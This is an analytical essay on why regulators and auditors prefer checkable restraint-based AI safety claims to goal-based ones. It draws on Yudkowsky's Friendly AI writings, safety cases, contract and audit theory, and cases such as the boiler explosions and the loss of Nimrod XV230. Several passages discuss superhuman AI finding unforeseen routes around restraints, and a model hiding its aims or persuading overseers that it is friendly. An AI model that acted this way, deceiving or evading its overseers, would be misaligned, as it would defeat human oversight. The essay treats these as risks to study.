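# Why regulators, auditors and boards favour AI safety claims they can check

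## Restraint-based and goal-based safety claims

People who build or oversee AI systems give two broad kinds of reason for calling a system safe, meaning that it won't do serious harm. A restraint-based claim is about limits around the system or on its use, such as running it on an isolated network, letting few employees open its files, or having a monitor watch its output. A goal-based claim is about what the system aims at, and amounts to saying that it would not cause harm even if it could.

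Since 2001, proponents of Friendly AI have argued that safety claims about a system smarter than its makers must rest on its goals, because no restraint on such a system can be trusted. The rules that regulators, auditors and company boards set for AI mostly cover security, access, monitoring and documentation, and seldom address a model's goals. One possible explanation is that outsiders can check restraints but not goals. If that is the whole explanation, the spread of such rules is poor evidence that the restraints would hold.

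### The Friendly AI texts

The founding text is *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length design study by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He asked how to build a system that benefits people and continues to do so after it has improved itself far past the human level. That requirement rules out any method that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false things. Yudkowsky thought such methods might work very well for a while but would then fail completely. He also told designers to assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an AI.

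Yudkowsky's 2001 text assumes that restraints will fail in order to build in a safety margin. He borrowed this approach from engineering, where a cautious bridge designer supposes that ten times the expected number of people will cross, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. A system that stays Friendly when it has the power to rebuild matter will probably stay Friendly when it runs the traffic lights, but the reverse does not follow. The assumption was not based on experiments, and in 2001 there was nothing to experiment on.

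Yudkowsky also thought designers put their effort in the wrong place. People picture an AI as a resentful servant and pile up safeguards against its rebellion, but those safeguards only come into play long after something has gone wrong. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. The short introduction *What is Friendly AI?* repeats that sentence and denies that a properly designed system consists of "endless safeguards and coercions". Yudkowsky still expected a Friendly AI to help build protections against turning into something it would itself regard as unFriendly, because a stray particle of radiation can flip a bit in memory and a programmer can make an error. But he denied that restraints can protect anyone from a system that is working against them.

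*Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) restated the position for a volume on global catastrophes and became the standard introduction. Yudkowsky argues that a technique for making AI safe must not assume that programmers can monitor or rewrite the system against its will, or keep control of the button that rewards it. In his view, the one indispensable protection is a system that does not aim to hurt people. Other defences can supplement it, but none is safe without it.

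Later writers mostly use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's names for the two approaches. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he called limiting what a system can do "capability control" and shaping its goals "motivation selection". Capability control covers confinement, incentives, deliberately stunting the system's abilities, and tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection includes writing the goals in directly and enhancing a mind that already has decent motives. Bostrom regarded capability control as temporary and auxiliary at best. His categories match restraint-based and goal-based claims fairly well, though not perfectly, because a stunted system lacks an ability rather than being prevented from using it.

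### The argument about unlisted routes

The doctrine's central argument starts from the observation that a capable system's results are often easier to predict than its actions. A chess player who could predict every move of a stronger opponent would be at least as strong as that opponent. The weaker player can still predict who will win. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of the 2008 chapter, gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he is confident that the car will reach the airport.

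Each restraint on an AI system blocks something its designers thought the system might do. An isolated network stops the system from acting through the internet, a rule against employees working alone stops it from exploiting one careless person, and a monitor stops the behaviour it was built to recognise.

Claiming in advance that restraints will hold means claiming that every way around them is closed, including ways the designers have not imagined. If the system is no cleverer than its designers, they can hire people to attack the restraints, and the attackers' ideas will be a fair sample of what the system might try. If the system is smarter, the sample will leave out the ideas that only a smarter mind would have, which are the ones the designers need to see. A record of past success does not solve this problem, because it only covers the systems that existed at the time.

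The doctrine concludes that designers need a claim that does not depend on the list, such as the claim that the system is not looking for a way out.

This argument shows that nobody can prove a restraint sound by listing the attacks on it. People sometimes also conclude that the restraint will fail, which does not follow. Engineers vouch for things without listing every case. Yudkowsky mentions bridges, which get a safety margin, and a chip with 155 million transistors, whose makers can have a machine check a formal proof that the design is valid. Perhaps some restraints could earn confidence in the same way. But unlike the load on a bridge, an attack on a restraint can be aimed at its weakest point. And a proof about a chip covers only the chip as its makers described it, so it leaves out threats such as a technician with keys to the building.

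Goal-based safety has the same weakness, which is more awkward for the doctrine. It places safety in the system's goals but gives outsiders no way to tell whether those goals are right. Yudkowsky's cautious assumption in 2001 was that an AI's thinking is opaque, and that the AI "would probably succeed in hiding unFriendly cognition if it tried". His 2008 chapter describes a case where the AI hides nothing. Programmers train a system to value smiling human faces. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by being useful to people, so its behaviour during development would have looked fine. Once it is powerful, it can fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles instead.

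Many people have replied that the doctrine was premature. Restraints may be enough for systems that are not yet superhuman, meaning they cannot outdo their overseers at the tasks that matter for escaping or defeating oversight, and those systems come first. Yudkowsky had granted that such measures might work for a time. The philosopher Colin Allen, in a response printed with Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that engineering always involves cycles of testing and refinement. Yudkowsky would answer that such cycles need failures that people survive, and he expected sharp jumps in capability that might not allow any. The objection that the doctrine was premature seems right for as long as somebody can tell whether a system is superhuman in this sense.

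### What an outsider can check

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that "the weights sit behind two-person access" and that "the model does not want to deceive us". The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Two-person access means that no employee can open the file without a colleague's approval. In the second statement, "want" refers to what the model steers towards and doesn't imply feelings. Yudkowsky calls the region of possible futures into which an optimisation process steers its target. On that reading, the developer is claiming that misleading people is neither part of the model's target nor a means it would use to get there.

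A claim is *legible* if it uses standard terms that an outsider can read, compare and record without relying on an insider's judgment. The access claim easily meets this standard, since a regulator could compare the access rules of five companies side by side. The deception claim doesn't, because the regulator would have to ask the developer whether "deceiving" meant making false statements, making true but misleading ones, or concealing a plan, and whether it had counted borderline cases.

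A claim is *auditable* if an independent party can gather evidence and test it against a stated criterion. For the access claim, an auditor would read the storage system's configuration, get the list of accounts with access, compare the approval log with the record of when anyone opened the file, and then try to open it with a single login. For the deception claim, the auditor could read transcripts, set up situations in which lying would benefit the model, and examine the model's internal activity. Auditors have begun to do this kind of work, but a clean result is hard to interpret. In an exchange on the economics site Econlib (2016), one party says a system with bad aims would persuade its programmers that it is friendly, hide its real thoughts from them, and show no sign of its aims until it was nearly certain of winning. The other party replies, "Agree." If they are right, an honest model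 and a sufficiently skilled liar produce the same transcripts, and only evidence from inside the model could distinguish them.

The doctrine's supporters had some interest in audits. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* lists auditability, along with transparency and predictability, among the criteria for algorithms that take over social functions.

A claim is *enforceable* if an outsider can prove a breach to a third party, such as a court, that can impose a penalty. One log entry showing that an employee opened the weights alone on a certain date is enough to prove a breach of the access claim. It is hard to say what would breach the goal-based claim, because a false answer may be a mistake. The evidence is stronger if the model's own written reasoning contained the true answer, but the developer can still blame a quirk of training, and the court would have to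 decide what the model was aiming at.

*Assurance* is justified confidence that a claim is true, and a claim can be true without it. Some existing model may have no tendency to deceive anyone. The deception claim would then be true of that model, but nobody has assurance of it. With the access claim, the risk is that people read too much into it. An auditor can give excellent assurance that two people must approve each opening of the file, but that doesn't show whether a very persuasive system could persuade both of them to approve, and the unlisted routes remain.

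In 2001 Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could write a law that a court could objectively verify and that also guaranteed a Friendly AI. He thought an inspector could fairly easily verify a rule from the Foresight Guidelines, a set of recommendations for nanotechnology, that self-replicating devices should encrypt their own blueprints. An inspector could also verify, with more trouble, that an AI project used particular design features from his theory. But he saw no way to verify that the programmers had avoided rationalising to themselves, or that the AI still shared their purposes. He compared a law requiring Friendliness to a law requiring modular code, under which programmers who do not grasp the idea would write code that only looks modular. He expected that the only regulations anyone could practically enforce would be the kind he thought useless, such as a demand for rules that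 the AI cannot override. He preferred informal pressure from people able to judge a project.

### Safety cases and frontier AI frameworks

Most formal safety claims about advanced models now appear in two kinds of document, safety cases and frontier AI frameworks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an explicit, step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and it goes to the people who decide whether to proceed. The starting presumption is that the system is unsafe. A frontier AI framework, which Buhl and colleagues call a safety framework, is a developer's published, company-wide plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic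 risks from all its most capable models. It typically names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them, and lists the protections the company will add once a model crosses one. When Buhl and colleagues wrote the paper, sixteen companies had promised to publish such a framework and four had done so.

A safety case can rest on either kind of claim. For models with very dangerous capabilities, Buhl and colleagues suggest arguing that effective safeguards are in place, which is restraint-based, or that the system will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophe, which is goal-based. For the models of 2024, they instead sketch an inability argument, that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried. This argument does not depend on the model's safeguards or goals, but it no longer holds once the model becomes capable enough.

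Their sketch also shows that a checkable fact can fall far short of proving the conclusion it supports. The sample objective is that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. An access log confirming two-person access could be included as evidence, but somebody would still have to argue from it to that probability. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases give a false sense of assurance. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, and that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

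### Three separable claims

The thesis examined here is that institutions favour restraints, that they do so because restraints can be checked, and that this preference does not show that restraints work on superhuman systems. Any one of these claims could be false while the others are true, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The claim that institutions favour restraints is based on a reading of what they have adopted. A statute that penalised a developer for its model's goals, and stated how to test for them, would be evidence against that claim.

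The causal claim is harder to establish because there are rival explanations. Restraints address dangers that already exist, such as theft and misuse, and companies had adopted many of them before anyone required them. Yudkowsky's 2001 account was only partly about enforcement. He also thought that people get a psychological lift from rules that sound unbreakable, and would have written such rules anyway. If checkability is the cause, institutions should tend to leave out restraints that no outsider can verify, and should start to accept goal-based claims once auditors have a test for them that they trust. The rival explanations do not obviously predict either pattern.

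If institutions would have adopted the same restraints whether or not these could contain a superhuman system, then adoption is not evidence that the restraints would contain one, though they still might. Adoption would be better evidence if institutions had first tested the restraints against a system close to superhuman.

Many adopted restraints limit thieves and users, as two-person access mainly does, while others limit the model itself, as a block on its network connections does. The doctrine challenges the restraints that limit the model, so the cases below note whom or what each rule limits.

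## Why institutions ask for what can be checked

Checkability can explain the preference for restraints only if regulators and boards have a reason to care about proof as well as danger. Economists, historians and sociologists worked out several such reasons long before anyone regulated AI, and these reasons lead to somewhat different predictions.

### Promises that a court can enforce

Hart's Nobel prize lecture in economics, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), starts from the fact that real contracts are vague and leave out important things, whereas formal economic theory used to assume that contracts covered every possible event. Hart imagines a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for pure coal. Coal has many possible impurities, so the parties cannot spell out in advance what purity means. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out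 to be ash. The mine may be within its rights to deliver coal full of ash, and it can demand a high price for anything better.

Private prisons are a closer parallel to AI. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny studied the contracts that American governments sign with prison companies. These contracts cover food, hygiene, health care, work and recreation in detail, but leave large gaps on the use of force and the quality of guards. The gaps let a company save money by hiring unqualified guards at low wages, and Hart cites some evidence that private prisons are more violent. The contracts probably cover meals in more detail than violence because a clause about meals is much easier to write and enforce, not because anyone thought meals mattered more.

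Economists call a fact observable but not verifiable when the parties involved know it but cannot prove it to a court. For example, an employer and an employee may both know that the employee did excellent work, but if the employer refuses to pay the bonus, the employee has nothing to show a judge. A regulator that wants to fine a company can likewise know of a violation and be unable to prove it.

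Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that a clever enough contract can sometimes get round this. In Hart's version, a mine manager announces what it costs her to supply coal, and the power plant can challenge her figure. If it does, she immediately pays a large fine and is offered a price halfway between her figure and the plant's lower one. If she accepts, she must have lied, because she would lose money at the cost she announced, and the plant collects her fine. If she refuses, the plant pays a fine for a false challenge. She can foresee this, so she tells the truth from the start. Hart knows of no real contract that works this way, and he attributes that to people not being fully rational.

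A scheme like this relies on the manager knowing her own costs. Penalising developers for false goal-based promises would likewise rely on them knowing what their models aim at, and they may not. A developer could then make a false promise in good faith, and no penalty for lying would make it reveal what it does not know.

Hart's main argument is that the owner decides the matters a contract leaves out. A government that runs its own prison can forbid the warden to hire unqualified guards, even if nobody foresaw the problem, but a government that has hired a company to run the prison must bargain for the change. By the same reasoning, a regulator that only writes rules leaves the developer to decide everything the rules do not mention, which probably includes most of what happens in training.

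### Officials who judge from a distance

The political scientist James Scott made legibility the theme of *Seeing Like a State* (1998). In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber the state's woods would yield, so they counted only the timber. They and their successors then replanted the woods with a single species, in straight rows of trees the same age, to make the timber easier to count. The first generation of trees did very well, but the second grew much worse because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, dead wood and mixed species that had kept the soil rich. Scott thought that officials who see only what they record tend to reshape the world to match the record. Similarly, a regulator that records only access rules may in time get laboratories with excellent access rules but learn little else about them.

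In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter concluded that officials choose figures and fixed procedures over expert judgement mainly when outsiders distrust them. British actuaries in the 1850s had enough standing to tell Parliament that no formula could replace their judgement. Rival agencies, railways and power companies attacked the US Army Corps of Engineers' projects, and the Corps developed ever stricter rules for calculating costs and benefits. On this account, the weaker an official's authority, the more he needs a method that leaves little to his discretion. Most AI regulators are new and know less about the models than the companies do, so one would expect them to lean heavily on fixed tests. A developer's own safety staff have less need to justify themselves to outsiders, and might rely more on judgement, including judgement about goals.

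There are also good reasons to want checkable rules whether or not they could stop a superhuman system. Suppose two laboratories each claim their model has harmless aims, and the regulator believes only the one with the more persuasive scientists. The other can fairly complain of unequal treatment. If the rule requires two-person access to the weights, both laboratories face the same test, whichever official inspects them.

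Due process requires that a company can know in advance what counts as a breach, and can see the evidence and contest it before a neutral party. A charge that a model has bad goals hardly meets either requirement, and a regulator with the power to punish on that ground could punish almost anyone.

Institutions also favour checkable claims because of liability. After an accident, courts and insurers ask whether the company took the precautions a careful company would take, and a log of approvals helps them decide.

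Finally, a rule has to outlast the people who apply it. Inspectors retire, change jobs and sometimes go to work for the companies they inspected. If a check depends on one gifted person's reading of a model's transcripts, it is lost when that person leaves. Yudkowsky's alternative, informal pressure from people able to judge a project, gives up most of these protections.

### Rules about how a company manages itself

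Inspectors cannot detect every danger. In meat plants, US Department of Agriculture inspectors had to look at and smell carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is poor at finding bacteria. In 1996 the department began requiring each plant to identify its own hazards, choose the points in production where it could control them, set a limit for each point, monitor the limits and keep records. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) uses this as an example of rules that govern a company's planning, in contrast to technology-based rules, which prescribe equipment or methods, and performance-based rules, which prescribe a result and let companies decide how to reach it.

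A performance rule works only if the regulator can measure the result at a reasonable cost. A technology rule suits an industry whose companies work in similar ways with technology that changes slowly. If neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for making companies plan, because the companies know more than the regulator about their own risks. Advanced AI fits this case well, because nobody can measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, and methods change quickly. A frontier AI framework is a management plan of this kind.

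A regulator could favour documents and procedures simply because it does not know which restraints to demand. This motive differs slightly from wanting proof, though the two often go together. An inspector can confirm that a company has a plan and followed it far more easily than they can judge whether the plan is any good.

Coglianese and Lazer also conclude that a company will plan and act without being forced to if it expects to gain more from acting on the plan than the planning costs, and if the gain turns out to be real. A Massachusetts law requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the planned projects, presumably because using fewer chemicals often saves money. If acting on the plan would cost the company more than it gains, the regulator has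 to enforce both the planning and the action.

Enforcing only the second stage, by punishing companies for not carrying out plans they were free not to make, gives them a reason to plan less and to hide any useful but expensive measure they discover. A law that fined a developer for breaking its own framework, but set no requirements for the framework's content, would encourage vague frameworks in the same way. Food regulators, unlike AI regulators, can also sample the meat, so a bad plan has some chance of showing up in the product.

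Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control. Internal controls, the procedures an organisation uses to make sure its rules are followed, took on a public role, and organisations increasingly presented their performance in a form that auditors could examine. According to a summary of Power's research by his university, the London School of Economics, managers introduced numerical measures to make organisations "auditable" and "inspectable". Power argued that people expected more of audits than audits could deliver, and that audits often did unintended damage to the organisations they examined.

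In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses his critics' charge that he tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the effect one wants to explain. Someone who collects checkable AI rules and then credits checkability for their adoption makes the same mistake, so failed bills and rejected proposals matter as much as the rules that passed. The critics also said that Power had no theory of how auditing keeps spreading. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, he looked for one in the audit trail, the record that staff keep for later inspection. He argued that producing the trail shapes the habits of the people who produce it, which may be why auditing keeps growing despite the criticism.

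### Compliance as ceremony

The explanations from contract law and auditing assume that somebody checks. Meyer and Rowan (1977) doubted this in *Institutionalized Organizations*. The two sociologists argued that organisations adopt practices that laws, professions and public opinion treat as proper, which makes them look legitimate and helps them survive, whether or not the practices work. Companies need No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, even if nobody enforces them. They also commission economic analyses that perhaps nobody reads, and if a plan fails, managers can use these to show that they acted prudently.

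Following such practices often gets in the way of the work, so organisations keep the written rules that outsiders expect while staff do what the job requires. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. An inspection could expose the gap, so organisations try to keep inspections few or ceremonial. Outsiders often cooperate, because a trustee or a government agency finds it more comfortable to accept credentials at face value than to investigate them. A laboratory could decouple its safety rules by requiring two-person approval in its written policy while a colleague approves every request without reading it.

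Meyer and Rowan's theory is related to the checkability thesis but competes with it. If institutions adopt restraints because outsiders can check them, outsiders should be checking, and companies that fail should face consequences. If institutions adopt restraints because they look responsible, the rules will spread even where no outsider tests them, and companies will resist tests. A security rule that no outsider inspects therefore supports Meyer and Rowan's theory more than the checkability thesis.

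They took no position on the overall effect of ceremony. They thought that people who publicly commit themselves to a set of rules may also work hard behind the scenes to get good results.

### What happens to work that nobody measures

Checking one kind of work can change how much of another kind gets done. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters said teachers would work harder, while opponents said they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach what the tests covered. In the paper's model, the right policy depends on whether one kind of teaching makes the other easier or harder.

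A laboratory faces a similar choice between restraints, which outsiders can measure, and the goals of its models, which they cannot. Let e₁ be its effort on restraints and e₂ its effort on goals, and suppose that the total cost of that effort is

½e₁² + ½e₂² + γe₁e₂

Each kind of work gets more expensive as the laboratory does more of it, and γ (gamma) determines how one kind affects the cost of the other. The reward for a unit of restraint work is a₁, which an outside body can raise, for instance by fining laboratories whose security is poor. The reward for a unit of goal work, a₂, has to come from elsewhere, such as staff convictions or customers' dislike of models that mislead them. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that teachers would teach some higher-order thinking without extra pay for it.

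The laboratory does more of each kind of work until another unit would cost as much as it brings in. That means a₁ = e₁ + γe₂ and a₂ = e₂ + γe₁, and solving the two equations gives

e₁ = (a₁ − γa₂) / (1 − γ²)

e₂ = (a₂ − γa₁) / (1 − γ²)

The figures below are invented. In each pair of rows, only the reward on restraints changes.

| γ | Reward on restraints | Reward on goals | Effort on restraints | Effort on goals |
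| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.73 | 1.47 |

When γ is positive, work on restraints and work on goals compete. In a laboratory this could happen because both need the same few engineers, computing time or management attention. For example, a tougher security rule could make the people who were studying what the model aims at spend the next six months on access logs. In the example, raising the reward for work on restraints cuts effort on goals by two thirds, although the reward for goal work has not changed. If the reward for work on restraints reached 1.2, work on goals would stop.

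When γ is negative, each kind of work makes the other easier, so the same regulatory push increases both. Monitoring produces the transcripts that researchers need to study a model's behaviour, and a well-isolated test environment lets them see what the model does in situations where it could do damage.

The sign of γ depends on the laboratory and could change over time. New security duties might pull people away from other work in the first year and save them time in the third. One way to find out the sign at a particular company would be to see whether it hires people to meet a new security requirement or moves them over from research on goals.

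Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive how strongly to reward the measurable task. If outsiders can measure restraint work exactly, then with the cost function above the best reward equals the value of a unit of restraint work minus γ times the value of a unit of goal work. If each is worth 1, the best reward for restraint work is 0.5 when γ is 0.5, and 1.5 when γ is −0.5. If goal work is worth 1.3 instead, the best reward when γ is 0.5 falls to 0.35. So people who accept the goals-not-restraints doctrine and think the two kinds of work compete have a reason to oppose strong incentives for restraints, even if outsiders can measure restraints perfectly.

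In an extreme version of the model, the worker cares, apart from pay, only about the total time spent and not how it is divided among tasks. Any reward for the measurable task then draws all the effort to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for remodelling a house seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although the date is easy to check. A builder pursuing the bonus would neglect the care and attention to detail that the homeowner cannot measure. Commercial contracts do have such clauses, which they attribute to commercial buyers' ability to specify and monitor quality.

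Another of their results is that employers should limit an employee's outside activities most tightly when the work they are paying for is hardest to measure, so a bureaucrat on a fixed wage should have less freedom during office hours than a salesperson on commission. Applied to AI systems, this would mean that the less anyone can tell about a model's aims, the more closely they should limit what it can do. But the result assumes that the employer can impose the limits, and according to the doctrine, nobody can impose them on superhuman systems.

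### Other explanations for the same rules

Institutions could have adopted these rules without caring much about proof, because theft and misuse are more immediate risks than a model escaping its overseers. Someone could steal a model's weights now, and users can already ask a model to help with a cyberattack. A regulator that dealt with the most immediate risks first would start with security and access rules even if nobody could audit them. This explanation fits restraints on thieves and users well but restraints on the model itself less well, so finding many restraints on the model would count against it.

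Restraints may also cost less. A company can buy access controls and logging software from firms that have sold them to banks for decades, but nobody sells a reliable way to give a model good aims. However, an institution that chose by price would leave out expensive restraints, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence service. Cost and checkability are hard to separate in practice because mature, standard tools tend to be both cheap and easy to inspect.

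AI developers may have drafted the rules, or at least shaped them. Meyer and Rowan describe car makers trying to influence the legal standard for a satisfactory car and the court rules on when a car is good enough for its maker to escape liability. AI developers with similar influence would prefer rules that describe what they already do and resist a clause that made them answer for a model's goals. Comparing the first draft of a rule with its final text, and both with the frameworks companies had already published, would help show how much influence developers had.

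The simplest explanation is that restraints work on present systems. If a monitor catches most of current models' harmful actions, a regulator has a good reason to require one, and needs no view about superhuman systems. If this explanation is right, adoption is some evidence of how well restraints work now, and we would expect the regulator to cite tests and plan to reassess as models become more capable.

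Several of these explanations can be true of the same rule. Five questions help to tell them apart in a particular case:

1. What does the rule have someone check? If it covers only what a company has written down, a regulator that did not know what to demand could have produced it. A test of whether a particular restraint holds tells us more about the restraint.
2. Who does the checking? A company that examines itself, an auditor whom the company pays and a government inspector have different reasons to look hard.
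3. What sanction follows a failure? If there is none, Meyer and Rowan's account becomes more plausible, and so does the possibility that companies drafted the rule to suit themselves.
4. What reason did the institution give? People do not always give their real reasons. Still, a legislator who drops a clause and says that no court could apply it has supplied about as direct evidence for the checkability thesis as one can hope for.
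5. What evidence did the institution have about systems stronger than their overseers? Tests on weaker systems can justify a rule for those systems, but someone would still have to explain why the result should carry over to stronger ones.

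## Checkable safety rules in other industries: boilers, Nimrod and Volkswagen

Other industries adopted checkable safety rules long before anyone wrote them for AI, and some have records long enough to show whether the rules made people safer. Steam boilers became safer, but only partly because of inspection. A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire in flight a year after its makers completed a safety case for it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that passed the official emissions test but far exceeded the limit on the road.

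### Steam boilers

Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch (psi) and seldom exploded. In the early nineteenth century, engineers began to use pressures above 30 psi, and by the 1840s Britain had thousands of high-pressure boilers, many run by people who did not understand them. Boiler-minders raised the pressure by putting bricks on the safety valve, which was meant to let out excess steam. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* mentions a 12-year-old boy who had sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

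The table shows yearly averages worked out from Bartrip's figures.

| Period | Recorded explosions a year | Deaths a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1800–09 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1810–19 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| 1820–29 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 1830–39 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| 1840–49 | 10.4 | 20.9 |
| 1850–59 | 24.8 | 48.6 |
| 1860–69 | 48.3 | 71.0 |
| 1878–85 | 40.8 | 41.1 |

The early figures are almost certainly too low. Better recording and the spread of steam power explain part of the rise, but from about 1840 to 1869 deaths grew faster than the horsepower of the country's stationary engines. After about 1870, deaths fell while boiler use kept growing fast.

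Organised boiler inspection began in 1855, during the worst years for explosions, when the engineer William Fairbairn founded what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Of the 635 firms he had invited, 271 agreed to join. The association's inspectors regularly examined members' boilers, filed a report on each and gave the member a copy. Fairbairn wanted to prevent explosions and also to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". At first the association accepted no financial liability if a boiler it had inspected blew up, and from 1859 insurance companies drew customers away by offering inspection together with a policy. Many customers insured a boiler for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, to get the inspection cheaply. With so little at stake, the insurer sometimes did not bother to inspect.

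The records of one such company show what inspectors were looking for. In 1872 its chief engineer, Marten, published *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, which lists 1,046 explosions on land, on ships and on railways. He could assign a cause to 649 of them, and about 60 per cent of those came from faults in the boiler itself: corroded or worn plates, faulty construction, or internal tubes too weak for the pressure. Most of the others came from excess pressure or from plates that overheated, often because the water had run low.

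A visiting inspector could find many of the faults in the metal. Marten considered corrosion the greatest danger, and thought an inspector who could get at the plates needed only moderate vigilance to detect it. But owners often hid the corrosion by covering their boilers with brick, sand or ashes. They also disliked stopping work for an internal examination, so inspectors sometimes saw only the outside. No periodic visit could show whether the minder would put a brick on the valve the following week. Trade unions therefore wanted the state to test the people in charge of boilers, and in 1885 a spokesman at the Trades Union Congress said that compulsory inspection would not satisfy the working classes.

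Deaths from boiler explosions fell after 1870, but Bartrip concludes that private inspection "was never effective in controlling explosions", because nobody had to submit to it. In 1870 inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of Britain's 100,000 to 200,000 boilers. These boilers had good safety records, but the firms that paid for inspection tended to be careful ones anyway. An insurer could refuse to renew a policy on a dangerous boiler but could not shut it down, and some owners kept using boilers that an insurer had refused to cover. Meanwhile, mild steel was replacing wrought iron, and manufacturers had begun to rivet by machine. Bartrip does not claim to know how much each change contributed to the fall in deaths.

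The American evidence is similarly mixed. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of steamboats on the western rivers, linked a sharp initial drop in explosions to a federal law of 1852, but not to an earlier law of 1838. Boilers had been getting steadily safer per person-mile, and government research on boilers may have helped more than the rules did.

Explosions gave engineers evidence for improving both boilers and rules. In 1815 a cast-iron boiler in London burst because one side was too thin, and two years later a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, inspection, pressure tests and two safety valves on each boiler. At Aberaman in Wales in 1864, two boilers exploded together after people had watched them corrode for years and judged the corrosion too shallow to matter. An inspector using the same judgement would have passed them. Wrecks also helped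 to discredit the theory that steam could break down into explosive gases. A jury in Leicester still accepted that theory in 1866, although Marten thought the boiler had failed because a manhole had weakened its shell.

Marten wanted engineers to collect reports of explosions and use them as lawyers use precedents. The British state was slow to help. Fairbairn complained that inquest juries, who seldom understood boilers, almost always returned a verdict of accidental death. In 1871 a parliamentary committee rejected compulsory inspection, partly because it feared that owners would feel less responsible for safety. An Act of 1882 required notice of explosions and let the Board of Trade order an inquiry into each one, but it did not make inspection compulsory.

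A boiler explosion in March 1905 destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. According to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), the society later set up a five-person board, and the Massachusetts legislature endorsed the board's brief set of rules. The rules limited boiler pressure, with a maximum of 25 psi for cast iron, and covered details such as rivets. ASME issued the first edition of its national Boiler Code in 1914, over objections from some boiler makers and railway managers.

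A rule can deal with a fault that inspectors cannot find. In boilers, cracks can grow unseen for decades where one plate overlaps the next. Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old farm machinery, warns that a hammer test will not find them, and gives their slow growth as a reason for a rule in the ASME code against this type of construction. Inspectors can easily check how a boiler is built, even when they cannot find a crack. Checks could still go wrong. In 1910 a boiler with a faulty pressure gauge exploded at an ice company in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, and killed 17 people, months after a state inspector had approved it for 70 psi.

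### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched an exposed part of a duct that carried air at about 400 degrees between engines so that the crew could restart them in flight. The duct ran through the bottom of a bay, close to fuel pipes, according to a summary of the accident by the Society of Petroleum Engineers. The crew could not reach the fire, and the bay had no automatic fire suppression.

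The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), examined thirty years of the aircraft's history. Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led it, was a judge by the time he went over its findings with nuclear engineers some years later. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he said that poor design from the 1960s onwards had created the risk of fire, and that the safety case had been the best opportunity to find it.

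The Ministry of Defence had paid the aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, several hundred thousand pounds for the safety case, which took four years. The defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work involved listing the aircraft's hazards, assessing each one, and recording whether existing controls dealt with it. According to the Review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct, was both. The ministry's team nevertheless signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint presentation.

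Haddon-Cave thought the people involved had done a paperwork exercise because they assumed the Nimrod, which had flown for thirty years, was "safe anyway" and set out to document that. Hardly any of the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base knew that the safety case existed, and none helped to write it. Auditors of military safety cases tended to check whether people had followed the procedure, not whether the argument was sound. A few years earlier, a former railway inspector had similarly told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors would "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice.

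An engineer could have found the hazard by looking into the bay and seeing the hot duct near the fuel pipes, and a reader of the safety case could have seen that H73 was unresolved. The ministry had instead obtained assurance that the document existed and that the right people had handled it, a nearly pure case of what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

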